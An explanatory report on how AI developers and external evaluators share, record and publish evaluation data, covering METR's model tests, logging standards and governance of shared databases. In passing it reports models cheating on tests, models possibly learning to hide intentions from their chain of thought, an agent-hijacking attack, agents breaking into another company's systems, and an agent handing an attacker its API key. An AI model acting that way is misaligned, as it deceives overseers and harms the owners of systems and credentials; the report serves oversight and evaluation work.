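# Sharing and Interpreting AI Evaluation Data Between Developers and External Evaluators

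## What evaluation data are and who handles them

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Testers give the model questions or tasks, often in a simulated setting, and study its responses. Some tests look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. Others look for unwanted behaviour, such as lying, cheating or acting beyond instructions. Both developers, the companies that train the models, and external evaluators run these tests. External evaluators are non-profits, commercial firms and government institutes that test a developer's models or review its evidence.

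Evaluation data consist of a test's tasks, transcripts, scores and settings, along with the notes of the people who judged the runs. Usually no single party holds all of them. The developer has the model and knows how it was made, the evaluator has the tests, and anyone else who wants to check the result works from a published summary. Few rules govern what these parties share. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who give outsiders non-public information typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that these developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several people who work for evaluators helped write the paper, so they have a stake in the matter, but they also know the contracts.

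### One test, from task to verdict

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, published an unusually detailed account of its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model OpenAI released in late 2025. The table shows the usual arrangement when an outside organization tests a model this way, and the METR case adds detail.

| Stage | Who usually holds the data | What the others do not see |
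|---|---|---|
| Writing the task | External evaluator or government institute | The developer does not see the answers and grading rules |
| Running the model | Evaluator, with the traffic passing through the developer's servers | The evaluator does not see the model's internals or training data |
| Storing the transcript | The evaluator's team for that model | The public sees extracts at most |
| Scoring | Evaluator | Outsiders rarely see the individual judgement calls |
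| Summarising | Everyone, once the evaluator publishes | Readers do not see what the developer had removed |
| Concluding | Evaluator on risk, developer on release | Neither sees all the evidence behind the other's judgement |

METR started with 170 tasks. Ninety came from a large suite of software, cybersecurity and research problems, and the rest came from a set of demanding AI research tasks and a set of very short software chores. Each task has an estimate of how long a human needs to complete it, in most cases based on a contractor's attempt. Government institutes prepare in a similar way, but they can also build secret knowledge about threats into their tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it writes and reviews the experiments and a draft of the report before it gets the model, because the testing window leaves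 too little time afterwards.

Next the model attempts the tasks. It normally runs on computers that the developer controls, and the evaluator sends it requests and receives its answers through an application programming interface (API). The evaluator connects the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens, or word fragments, per attempt. Because the requests and answers pass through the developer's systems, the developer could in principle read the test as it happens. The evaluator gets the answers and sometimes the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. The evaluator seldom gets the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the training data.

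A transcript is the full record of one run: what the model was given, what it wrote, which tools it used and, if the developer shares it, the chain of thought. In a post on protecting confidential information, METR (2026) explains that even within the organisation, only the researchers working on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's output, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". The public sees less than these researchers do. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed what the organisation had cut from its public report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, context about an interim report to OpenAI, and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. He added that none of the cuts affected the conclusions.

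When the developer runs the test, outsiders may see no transcripts. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort disclosure into minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels. Evaluators get transcripts of the developer's own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) only at the comprehensive level. At the minimal level, they might get yes-or-no statements about what the internal tests found.

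Scoring is partly mechanical. Some tasks hide a "flag" in a computer system, and the model either finds it or does not. For open-ended questions, AISI uses a second language model as a grader, with marking rules from domain experts, and calibrates it against human scores. People still have to decide what counts as a success. METR, for example, ran a monitor over its transcripts to find runs in which the model had cheated, such as by exploiting a bug in the test, and manually re-scored the unambiguous cases as failures.

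METR then condensed the scores into one number, the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to how long the task takes a human. The estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Counting the cheating runs as successes raised the estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes, which made no substantive difference.

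With GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, the same choice largely determined the result. METR (2026) put the horizon at about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and beyond 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Someone who received only the final scores could not have known that the estimate depended on how a few people had read the transcripts.

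The verdict comes last. METR concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk, incremental improvement. It projected its time-horizon trend six months ahead, to a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and judged that even a horizon approaching 20 hours would fall short of what its two danger scenarios require. In one, AI speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and in the other, AI keeps itself running without human help. The conclusion also relied on assertions from OpenAI that METR assumed were true and did not verify. For example, OpenAI said that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results.

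The developer decides whether to release a model, though a government may pressure it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI began with a limited preview for selected partners because the US government had asked for one. An evaluator's doubts do not stop a launch. After OpenAI reported a fix to GPT-5.5's safeguards, AISI could not properly test their final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that this left the public to rely on OpenAI's word.

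The weight an outside assessment deserves depends on the analysts' independence, meaning how far they can choose their questions, methods and conclusions, and publish, without the developer's consent. METR did both OpenAI evaluations under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the posts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR described this review as a check for confidential material and said that it had not changed any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to rely on the exercise as formal oversight.

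### Why each side holds things back

Developers have more to keep secret than evaluators do. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what developers protect and why. Weights are costly to produce and dangerous to lose, competitors could copy the architecture and training methods, and training data may contain users' private material that the law forbids the company to pass on. Some motives for secrecy are less respectable. A developer that keeps its training data hidden is harder to sue for copyright infringement, and one that is vague about which version is being tested could show evaluators one model and sell another.

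These limits apply even to close partners. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave METR staff access close to that of its own employees but withheld customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that problems arise because what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to the risk. Training methods are an obvious example. If a developer has trained a model against its own chain of thought, the model may have learned to leave its intentions out of that chain of thought, and an evaluator who does not know about the training may trust the transcripts too much.

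Evaluators mainly protect the held-out test set, the items they keep secret so that nobody can train a model on them. A model trained on the questions may score well without having the skill being tested. This is hard to prevent when evaluators test through an API, because the questions pass through the developer's servers. Some developers offer customers "zero data retention", a promise not to store their traffic, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether external evaluations get such terms or how anyone would verify them. The makers of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private set off the company's servers. AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests.

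Evaluation methods can need protection too. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the carmaker's software recognised the official test from cues such as steering-wheel position and changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

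There is a decent argument against so much secrecy from evaluators. After an early test of one of its models, Anthropic said that it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour had it known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept this, but reply that the developer can tell the evaluator more about the model without seeing the test, and that some rediscovery of known facts is acceptable for the sake of independence. Their reply seems right for test items but weaker for scaffolds and settings, because the developer often knows best how to get full performance out of its own model.

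Developers and evaluators also withhold material that would help someone cause harm. A transcript from a biology test may include the names of specific pathogens, and one from a test of safeguards may show how to bypass them. The two sides' interests largely coincide here, and they usually redact such material, which means removing it from a report before publication.

Bucknall and colleagues express the conflict in set notation. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator requires from the owner. If the two sets overlap (P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅), there is a privacy problem. Similarly, P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and R_M is what the owner requires from the evaluator. If these also overlap, the problem is mutual, and protecting only the owner, as most proposals do, does not solve it. The owner usually needs only assurance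 that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed bounds, not access to the test items, but the simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluation.

### Two meanings of "sensitivity"

"Sensitivity" has two meanings in writing about evaluation data. The first is confidentiality, or how much harm disclosing the data would do, and access to highly sensitive data should be restricted. The second comes from statistics and medicine and is the probability that an analysis flags a problem when one exists, which equals one minus the false negative rate. "Detection power" is a clearer name for this second meaning.

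Data that are more useful to an evaluator also tend to reveal more about how the model works, which is partly why the two properties are easy to confuse. For example, log-probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each possible next token, let an evaluator estimate performance more precisely from fewer runs. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator could also use them to work out details of the model's size and architecture. An arbitrary serial number for each model version would be an exception. An evaluator could use it to check whether the tested model is the one on sale, and it need not reveal anything about how the model works.

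Giving evaluators more time also increases their detection power, and it reveals little confidential information. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model but got four. According to the voluntary standard under which SecureBio made its disclosure, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

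Where the analysis takes place affects both kinds of sensitivity. In central analysis, one body receives data from several sources and analyses them together. For its first Frontier Risk Report, for example, METR tested internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence from all four. In distributed analysis, the data stay with their holders, or several teams analyse separately, and only results are combined. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and then published their findings. A data holder is whoever has the data on its own systems, whether or not it owns them. If several holders feed a shared database, the steward is the body that runs it and applies its rules on access, use and correction. Distributed analysis can do without a steward, and may instead use tools such as secure enclaves,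 which are sealed parts of a computer that run agreed code on data the operator cannot read. Deciding which arrangement does better on speed, confidentiality and detection power depends on measurement as much as on principle.

### From informal pilots to evaluators inside

External testing of this kind is recent. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before its first public report in March 2023. It later described the work as an informal pilot of what an audit might involve, or a research collaboration, correcting the many people who had taken it for an audit. METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally expected the findings to inform the decision to deploy. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI gave it several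 early versions of GPT-4, but not the final version or any way to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples).

Governments began testing models soon after. AISI has built up its testing team since November 2023. In its first year, it reported results on four models from major companies, ran several pre-release tests and began joint work with its US counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These arrangements were voluntary. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes agreements under which CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after further analysis it combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

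In the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators more access. They committed to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic took in six METR staff as embedded evaluators in October. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, but many safety researchers told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program*, 2026) that the access fell far short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

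## Recording evaluation runs so that others can analyse them

Even an analyst with full access to a developer's files depends on what the people who ran the test wrote down. One source reported that LLaMA 65B, a language model from Meta, scored 63.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, while another reported 48.8. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) attributes the gap to the harness, the software that puts the questions to a model and marks its answers. Researchers at Hugging Face had to investigate at length to work this out, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. They could have seen it at once if both records had named the harness.

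### The minimum record

A second team needs enough information to rerun the test or rescore the original transcripts under a different rule. The table lists the required fields and the error that is likely if each one is missing.

| Field | What to write down | Error when it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Exact version, provider, temperature, reasoning effort, safeguards on or off | Readers credit the model with a difference that came from a setting |
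| Task version | Version of the benchmark and list of the items used | Readers compare scores on different questions |
| Prompts and tools | Instructions, scaffold and available tools | Readers mistake a missing tool for a missing skill |
| Token and time limits | Limits per attempt, and which runs hit them | Readers take an interrupted run for a failed one |
| Attempts | Number per task and the rule for combining them | Readers compare the best of five tries with a single try |
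| Full transcript | Every input, output, tool call and error message | Nobody can find cheating, refusals or broken tasks |
| Scoring rule | Grading code or rubric, and each decision by a judge | Readers take a change in marking for a change in ability |
| Exclusions | Every run left out, with the reason | The score moves because the denominator changed |
| Known faults | Bugs, ambiguous tasks and leaked answers found so far | Other teams repeat the mistake or rediscover it |

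A model's name alone does not identify the system under test, because the model's behaviour also depends on its settings and on the company serving it. Temperature controls how random the answers are, and reasoning effort controls how much the model reasons before answering. According to *Best Practice* (2026), companies that serve the same model can deliver materially different capabilities, for instance because one of them stores the weights at lower precision. *Best Practice* is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union.

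Batzner and colleagues found problems of this kind when they reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation suite. They compared the results with the official records item by item, which let them find causes that the average scores could not have shown. On one benchmark, the official records for the Pythia models contained empty answers scored as zero, whereas the rerun produced text that earned low scores. On another, the two runs followed the same recipe but used different questions because the data-processing software changed the order of the rows.

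A low score can mean that the model lacks a skill or that the setup prevented it from succeeding. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that tool errors account for more than half of the failures in some evaluations. They also cite cybersecurity tests in which the success rate rises by a similar number of points with each tenfold increase in tokens used. If the token limit isn't recorded, readers cannot tell where on that curve a score lies.

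The number of attempts can change a result even more. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. Given five attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. Its chance of succeeding every time is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Evaluators use both measures, and call the first pass@5 and the second pass^5. To estimate pass^k, Kirgis and colleagues average C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k) over all tasks, where nᵢ is the number of attempts at task i, cᵢ is the number of successes, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Calculating this requires the number of successes for each task, not just the overall average.

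The best evidence for keeping full transcripts comes from the same paper's study of τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that almost every agent failed or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. They then had language models read the transcripts and judge whether the grading was right, and checked those judgements by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had correct answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing those tasks raised the average pass^5 score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. The search was biased towards faults that lower scores, so the size of the rise is weak evidence about benchmarks in general. The faults look real, though, because another team had already found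 many of them. Kirgis and colleagues learned of that work only after finishing their own, and they now want a public register of each benchmark's known problems.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not make reading transcripts unnecessary, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find. They answer the objection that reading million-token transcripts is expensive, even when a language model does it, by arguing that a close reading of a few teaches more than extra runs would. Some of them work for organisations that make log-analysis tools, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But even if analysis is expensive, storing a transcript is cheap, and a team that deletes it can only get the evidence back by running the test again, if the model is still available.

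Scoring rules need the same care, since two different measures can share a name. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text. Its formula is exp(L/N), where L is the total prediction error and N is the length of the text. Batzner and colleagues show that, for the same L, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 if N counts tokens and 8.79 if N counts words.

Records should also state what each run was for. NAAIMES advises evaluators to adjust their prompts on one part of the test items and report results on another. If nobody labels the runs, a later analyst may mix the practice scores with the final ones and overestimate the model. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) gives a good example of a short setup note. The agent attempted 40 hacking challenges ten times each, for a total of 400 samples. It could submit any number of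 answers and use up to 2.5 million tokens per sample, with no limit on time or actions. It had a Bash shell and a Python interpreter, and its instructions described the tasks as cybersecurity work without calling them a test.

### Two records of one benchmark

In a hypothetical example, two teams test the same model on the same 100 tasks. Team A reports 62% and Team B reports 71%. A third team then uses Team B's records to recalculate the 71% score under Team A's rules, one field at a time.

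| Field | Team A | Team B | Team B's score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 62 of 100 | 68 of 96 | 71% |
| Dropped runs | Crashes count as failures | Four crashed tasks left out | 68 of 100, or 68% |
| Attempts | One per task | Best of two | 64 of 100, or 64% |
| Token limit | 1 million per attempt | 4 million per attempt | 62 of 100, or 62% |

Team B had left out four tasks on which its test environment crashed. Counting them as failures, as Team A did, lowers the score to 68%. Team B had also given the model two attempts at each task, and the model solved four tasks only on the second. Counting only first attempts leaves 64 successes. Two of those came after the millionth token, where Team A would have stopped the run, so 62 remain.

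To do this, the third team needs the list of excluded tasks, the score of every attempt and the number of tokens used to reach each success. If Team B had kept only the best result for each task, nobody could tell how much the second attempt had helped.

The recalculation is still an approximation. A crash doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, so rerunning the four tasks would be better than adopting either team's rule. A model told it has only a million tokens may also use them more sparingly than one told it has four million. The share of the gap due to each field depends on the order in which the third team makes the corrections. The dropped runs account for 2.8 points if corrected first and 2.6 if corrected last. Real records would seldom match this neatly, because a model's answers vary from run to run.

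Error bars would not have shown that the settings account for the difference. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the Wilson formula for proportions, are about 52% to 71% for Team A and 61% to 79% for Team B. Because these overlap, a reader might attribute the whole gap to chance.

### What the existing formats leave out

Batzner and colleagues designed Every Eval Ever to put evaluation results from any source into one format. Each record is a JSON file, structured text that software can read. It lists who produced the result, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the generation settings, and the scores and what they mean. An optional second file holds the prompts, answers and tool calls for each item. Converters translate the logs of three common evaluation harnesses, including AISI's Inspect. Contributors cannot overwrite an accepted record, and when two records conflict,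 as they did for LLaMA 65B, the repository keeps both. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. IBM Research estimates that reproducing the collection would cost up to $370,000, excluding the more expensive tests of agents and reasoning models.

The project accepts incomplete records because a strict standard would exclude much of the existing data, so many fields are empty. Averaged over the 31 source formats, only 23% of records give the temperature or the maximum number of tokens, and 27% name the platform that ran the model. If every record counts equally, only 2% name the platform. The format also only partly supports tests with several agents. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that when details of how a provider served the model are missing, their format can reveal a discrepancy but not always its cause.

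In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured these gaps more closely. Their software combines Every Eval Ever records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. It shows whether an outsider could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with others. They applied it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (the body of the paper gives 101,955). Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every record of an agent test lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent.

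Developers documented their results less thoroughly than outsiders did. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both had reported, the developers' records included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records included 16.6% of them on average. Such comparisons are rare, because 98.2% of all pairs had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had scored a model on the same metric, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold.

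These figures describe the public record, and evaluators may keep much better notes privately. Some settings may also be in an appendix that the converters missed. The 5% threshold does not account for sampling error, so some of the disagreements may be due to chance. A complete card does not prove that a test was sound, because the completeness score measures only whether the fields have content. The rerun check does not cover hardware or random seeds. Still, the gaps are so large that these caveats hardly change the conclusion that outsiders cannot rerun most published evaluations from the public record.

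Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes logs only for the evaluations it runs itself. The logs on its Benchmarking Hub give the prompt, the model's response and the score for every question, according to Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025). A reader who doubts a score can check the marking. When Epoch introduced the logs in February 2025, the public code only approximately matched the code used for each run. Epoch linked each run to the exact version internally and planned to make those links public.

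A run log doesn't show who paid the evaluators or how they were chosen. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form for recording this context. Evaluators state who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the client chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They also state their assumptions, the test's limitations and the reasons for their choices. A card for SecureBio's work on OpenAI's Astra model, for example, would state that SecureBio had four days with the model.

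Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each item, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluators were selected and paid. The scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report that had no review can get full marks if it discloses this and explains why. Audit Cards leave most technical settings to other guides, so they need to accompany a run record.

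### What the official guidance asks for

In its July 2026 guidance, which covers most of the minimum record, NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with its environment, along with the logs of any language model that acts as a judge. It also advises them to record the model version, provider, exact code version and all settings, and to give each version of an evaluation its own number.

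NAAIMES treats marking and generation differently when comparing models. The same graders should mark every model's outputs against the same criteria. Prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. By this standard, Team B in the example could allow more tokens to find the model's best performance, but it should have disclosed that it was comparing a best-of-two score with a single try.

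The guidance covers automated tests of models, mostly of their capabilities, and leaves tests of agents to other documents. This is a large gap, because tools and limits matter most in tests of agents. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), NAAIMES members will give particular attention to agents in their next round of work. NAAIMES also does not say which items an evaluator with little money should prioritise. The settings and raw transcripts seem the obvious priority, since the evaluator can add labels and analysis later.

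Evaluators who record their runs must still decide how much of the record to publish. NAAIMES members listed this as an unresolved question in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, after meeting in San Diego in 2025. The Canadian AI Safety Institute has since proposed an answer in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, hosted by Canada's innovation department, ISED. It recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default and, at a minimum, disclose the test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limitations of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

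The institute wants confidence intervals in almost every report. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. The institute also matches the level of detail to the audience. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments may get more sensitive material, and developers may need the full details of a vulnerability to fix it.

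### Why evaluators should not publish everything

Publishing full logs reveals the test items in them. Epoch makes visitors to its log viewer solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, but anyone who gets past it can copy the questions. Some evaluators add a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that helps them detect later whether a model has trained on the data, but does not prevent the leak. The Canadian institute recommends holding back some of the items, but notes that evaluators may need to hold back a large proportion to make much difference, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material.

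Other transcripts contain dangerous or private material. The institute suggests replacing dangerous material with a published account of how the evaluators built and validated the dataset, along with metadata and perhaps some synthetic examples. Logs of real conversations may contain personal details, which Dubois and colleagues advise analysts to filter out when preparing the data.

Removing details from logs can also remove evidence of flaws in an evaluation. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed that it was being tested. Researchers noticed this only later, and removing file paths from the logs for privacy would have hidden the flaw. Kirgis and colleagues therefore combine anonymisation with gated access, in which approved analysts can see transcripts that the public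 cannot. Whoever runs the database sets the terms of that access.

These concerns don't justify leaving out basic settings such as the token limit and the number of attempts, because those settings don't reveal test questions or dangerous instructions. Evaluators can nearly always publish the settings and scores of every run, even when they have to restrict the transcripts.

One compromise is to publish the transcripts once the evaluator stops using the test, when leaked questions no longer matter. By then, however, the developer may have released the model long ago. Delay also does not make it safe to publish dangerous content, such as instructions for making a weapon.

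Encryption lets evaluators post a copy of the logs immediately and give the key only to vetted analysts. If they also publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the original file, anyone who later gets the logs can check that nobody has altered them since. But one careless key holder could expose all the logs, and the evaluator cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

Sharing a sample of transcripts reveals less than sharing all of them, but it makes rare problems harder to detect. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 transcripts and the model cheated in five of them. A random sample of 50 has only about a 23% chance of including at least one of the five. A sample that size is more useful for finding common problems, such as a grader often misapplying the rules. Someone other than the evaluator should choose the sample, because the evaluator could leave out embarrassing transcripts.

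## Setting the rules for a shared evaluation database

Members of a shared database should agree on its rules before anyone deposits a record. Once the steward has everyone's data, members who benefit from a gap in the rules have a reason to oppose fixing it. Two public disputes, over the FrontierMath benchmark and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, show which gaps matter most.

### Who owns the data

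Contributors could keep ownership of their data and license it to the database, the steward could own all the data, or sponsors could own the data from work they paid for. Developers and evaluators will join more readily if they keep ownership of their data. A steward that owns the data can reanalyse it without asking anyone, but few developers would hand over transcripts from an unreleased model on those terms. Sponsor ownership makes it easier to raise money but has drawbacks, as FrontierMath shows.

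FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI assembled with outside mathematicians. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored slightly over 25%. Earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The public learned the same day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, which many of the mathematicians had not known when they wrote the problems.

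Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and can see all of them and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 held-out problems. Epoch may test any developer's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only ahead of the o3 announcement.

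The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch told only some of them, without naming the company. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. The held-out set was also late. Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that it was still being developed and that Epoch could not vouch for o3's score until it had run its own test, though he personally believed the score.

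Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to publish such arrangements, but it did not end OpenAI's privileged access. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier, with their solutions, while Epoch withholds the other 20 completely. This split allows a rough check of whether access inflated OpenAI's scores. GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, solved five of the 20 withheld problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI could see (11%). The numbers are small and the two groups may differ in difficulty, but if access had inflated the score, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see.

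Permissions mattered more here than ownership. Epoch could test models and publish scores without owning the problems, but no third party could check the problems without OpenAI's consent. Contributors to a shared database can therefore keep ownership of their data if they each grant a licence to rescore it, publish the findings and disclose who paid.

### Who acts as steward

A developer has the servers and security staff to run the database, but its rivals would be giving it their test results. An evaluator knows the data best, though it would control records that others need to check its work. A government institute can handle secret information about threats, but developers may hesitate to fill a database that a regulator can read, especially a foreign one. A consortium of developers and evaluators would spread control among its members, but it might decide slowly, and its largest contributors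 could get their way by threatening to leave.

A separate body that sells no models and has no evaluations of its own to defend is probably best placed to set the rules, with both developers and evaluators on its board and neither group in the majority. Even a neutral body can lose its neutrality over time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some of the problems they found at Chatbot Arena, which began as an academic project, may have grown gradually out of concessions to large developers.

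### Who may read which layer

If access to the database is all or nothing, only members trusted with its most sensitive item can see any of it. It is better to set access separately for each layer. The table gives a reasonable default.

| Layer | Who may read it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Settings, scores and known faults | Everyone | Readers need them to compare results, and they contain no test items |
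| Transcripts from released models | Approved researchers, then everyone once the test is retired | They contain test items |
| Transcripts from unreleased models, and hidden chains of thought | Named analysts, for one project | They reveal a developer's plans and methods |
| Held-out items and answers | The evaluator that wrote them and whoever runs the test | Other readers could leak them or train on them |
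| Architecture, training methods and release dates | Named analysts cleared by the developer | Competitors could profit from them |

Discussions of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have produced a common vocabulary for access. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and it doesn't define these further. Charnock and colleagues propose one access level for each:

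- **AL1** is black-box access, in which evaluators send the model requests and read its answers, with minimal information about it. It might suit a minor update.
- **AL2** is grey-box access, which adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities, and substantial information. It might suit a model with a significant jump in capabilities.
- **AL3** is white-box access, which includes the model's internal activations and the ability to fine-tune it, with comprehensive information. It might suit a step change in capabilities, or a case where the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation.

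The researchers matched these levels to the Code using their own reading of it, which regulators need not accept. The levels also describe what an evaluator may do with a model, so a steward has to translate them into rules about records. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) partly do this by sorting types of data by access level. They consulted 39 experts, with support from Google. In their table, evaluators get minimal documentation of the training and evaluation data at AL1, metadata and evaluation results at AL2, and the full training data and the developer's threat models at AL3.

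Hurel and colleagues place the raw chain of thought at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues say that black-box access sometimes includes it. Two members could therefore both promise "AL1 access" when only one means to share the raw chain of thought, and this difference greatly affects whether an analyst can spot a model reasoning about how to cheat. Rules for a database should therefore name each type of data and use the levels only as shorthand.

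### How METR separates its data, and where this failed

METR already handles confidential data from several competing developers, so its practice is a useful model for a steward. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. The levels cover funding, policy work and relations with developers as well as access to models. Prefixes on documents and chat channels show the level, so staff don't have to remember what is secret. Software also blocks staff from sharing a document externally unless someone has marked it for external sharing.

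At the most restricted level, only the researchers on an evaluation know which developer's model they are testing, and they use the animal codenames even among themselves. For each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of its agent and analysis code that only those researchers can open. New staff practise deflecting questions in mock conversations. The policy lists less obvious leaks for them to avoid, such as calendar entries shown on meeting-room displays and prediction-market bets on things they know from work.

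This separation makes mistakes harder to detect, because colleagues who can't see a transcript can't notice when the team has misread it. A steward could reduce this problem by authorizing one or two reviewers from outside each project to read its transcripts.

In August, METR (2026) described two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, which was reachable from the internet but protected by a Google login. An AI-written app on the server had a flaw that silently disabled the login. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its API key, the credential that lets software use a model, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use huge numbers of tokens and produce strange errors. The developer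 had also provided the credits for free, so there was no bill and no spending limit.

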